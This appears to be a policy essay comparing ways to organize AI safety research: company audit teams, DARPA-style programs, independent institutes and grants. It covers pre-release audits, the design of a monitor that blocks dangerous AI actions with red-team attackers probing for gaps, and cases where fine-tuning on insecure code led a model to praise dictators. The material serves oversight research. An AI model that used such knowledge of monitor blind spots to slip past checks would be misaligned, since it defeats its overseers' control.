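Resolution, LawZero and RESI are independent institutes. RESI studies, among other things, whether safety guarantees still hold when people combine several systems. The table compares this kind of organization with the others. Its entries describe what is typical, and a good manager or an unusual contract could change some of them.

| Arrangement | How clear the goal must be | How much people must already know | Access to frontier models | Time horizon | Route to adoption | Main way of failing |
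|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | Clear enough to win chips and staff | Little, since current models supply the problems | Full, but only to its own company's | Usually the next few releases | Colleagues who train and run the models | Urgent work and the company's interests crowd out other questions |
| DARPA-style program | Clear enough for a final test | Enough to make success in a few years plausible | Through a partner | Three to five years | A lab or agency that joins at the start | Teams pass the test without solving the problem |
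| Mission program | One result that everyone can recognize | The basic theory | By agreement or by law | Until it succeeds or loses support | The government uses the result or makes labs use it | It spends a fortune on the wrong idea |
| Independent institute | A direction is enough | Little, if it has good people | Limited, unless labs trust its security | As long as its donors pay | Persuading labs and governments | Labs can't or won't use its results |
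| Open grants | Each applicant sets her own | Little | Mostly openly available models | A few years per grant | Publication | Nobody connects the results |

A focused research organization would most resemble the DARPA-style program in this table, except that it would do the research itself. A shared laboratory would combine features of an institute and open grants.

### Auditing a model before release

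Company teams are well suited to auditing a model in the weeks before its release. An auditor needs the model's internal activations, its training history and people who can explain both, and a company team has all of these. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what a team can do with this access. A university grant holder would probably get the model only after its release. Resolution itself says that people inside the labs are best placed to tackle some problems.

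The drawback is that the team's employer wants to release the model. The company therefore needs an outside body to choose some of the tests and see all the results. A government institute is the most obvious candidate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the UK Institute had already strengthened labs' safeguards by being an independent voice. He also found that other governments paid more attention to research by nonprofits such as METR when the Institute presented it alongside its own. Irving was the Institute's chief scientist, so he is not neutral, but both claims are plausible.

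The Institute would need staff who know what a company could leave out of an audit. Irving thinks many safety researchers at the labs should move to governments, because each additional researcher at a lab now adds less. He wants some to stay, since somebody has to do the audits. Those who move could connect the labs and government, because they know which records to ask for. But the government's auditors also need a right to see those records, preferably in law, or a company could refuse when it has something to hide.

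### Building a tool with a measurable target

A DARPA-style program works well for a funder who wants, for example, a monitor that stops 99% of a defined set of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. The program manager can state the target, pay competing teams to meet it, and hire attackers to look for dangerous actions that their monitors miss.

She may not need many people to build it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes how Claude fixed ten alignment failures in other models, with each attempt using only about 30 minutes of training on one powerful chip. 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and the best of Claude's did better than theirs. Claude's methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one it had practiced on. Giving Claude the researchers' ideas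 as a starting point didn't improve its results.

A manager who can measure success should therefore spend less on people who search for a method and more on people who design the test. A monitor could catch 99% of the known dangerous actions on a list and still miss a serious one that isn't on it. The people who choose the list should work separately from the teams building the monitor, and should withhold some of the dangerous actions until the final test.

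The program also has to work with a company team, because the monitor must be cheap and fast enough to use on real traffic. The manager should arrange this herself. Before choosing contractors, she could get a lab to state the highest cost and delay it would accept, and to promise a trial if the monitor stayed within those limits. If several labs adopted the monitor, a focused research organization could maintain it for a few years, since no lab has much reason to maintain a tool for its rivals.

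### Explaining why trained behavior carries over

Around 2022, Irving worked on a DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow, which had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Later models generalize better, but still in surprising ways. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code, without saying that the code was insecure, found that it also began to praise dictators. OpenAI has found that good behavior learned in training can spread too.

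Irving suspects that language models learn from human writing which traits tend to go together, so a change in one trait brings others with it. He told 80,000 Hours that he would like a simple mathematical model in which a network learns from human text, produces new data, trains on that data and repeats. If the mathematical model reproduced the effects researchers have seen in language models, they could use it to study which kinds of training preserve good behavior. He also imagines saving perhaps 1,000 copies of a small network at different points in different training runs, to map where training branches toward good or bad behavior. Developers could then take more care near those branches.

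An independent institute suits this work best. Nobody can yet define the result exactly enough for a mission program. A DARPA-style manager could test a theory's predictions but might not wait for the theory to be developed. Open grants could produce good ideas, but the work needs mathematicians and experimenters who revise each other's ideas for years. An institute's staff could also keep looking for an explanation after a lab had found a fix.

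Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving, objected that a lab could run such experiments more easily, because some of the questions concern the huge amount of further training that companies give their models. Irving answered that several of the main findings came from small, openly available models, and that the labs have hardly any theorists. That is a good reason to look for explanations outside the labs, but a less convincing reason to test them there, since an explanation that works for small networks could fail after the long training that only companies can afford.

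The institute and a company team therefore have to work together, and this is the hardest connection to make. Irving expects Resolution to show in theory or small experiments that one training method works and another fails, after which labs could repeat the comparison on their own systems. But a company team that is short of chips and busy with the next release has little reason to test an outsider's theory. Resolution also warns that labs may not share their most advanced models without strong security, and may not be free to decide alone who gets access.

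The model can stay inside the company. The theorists could write down what they expect to happen when a lab trains a model in two different ways, and a researcher at the lab could then train the model both ways and report the results, whatever they were. The institute could pay that researcher to spend a year or two at the lab, somewhat as Kelly stationed Bell's engineers at Western Electric's factories. Because the institute would pay her, the lab would find it harder to move her to release work. She would also need a written right to publish predictions that failed.

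Coefficient Giving could fund such posts, since it already supports Resolution. Its *Project Tailwind* is looking for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", and getting theories tested on frontier models fits that description. A small organization could arrange these tests for several institutes and labs. Because it could not make a lab run an experiment, it should get each lab to commit a fixed amount of compute before the theorists start work.
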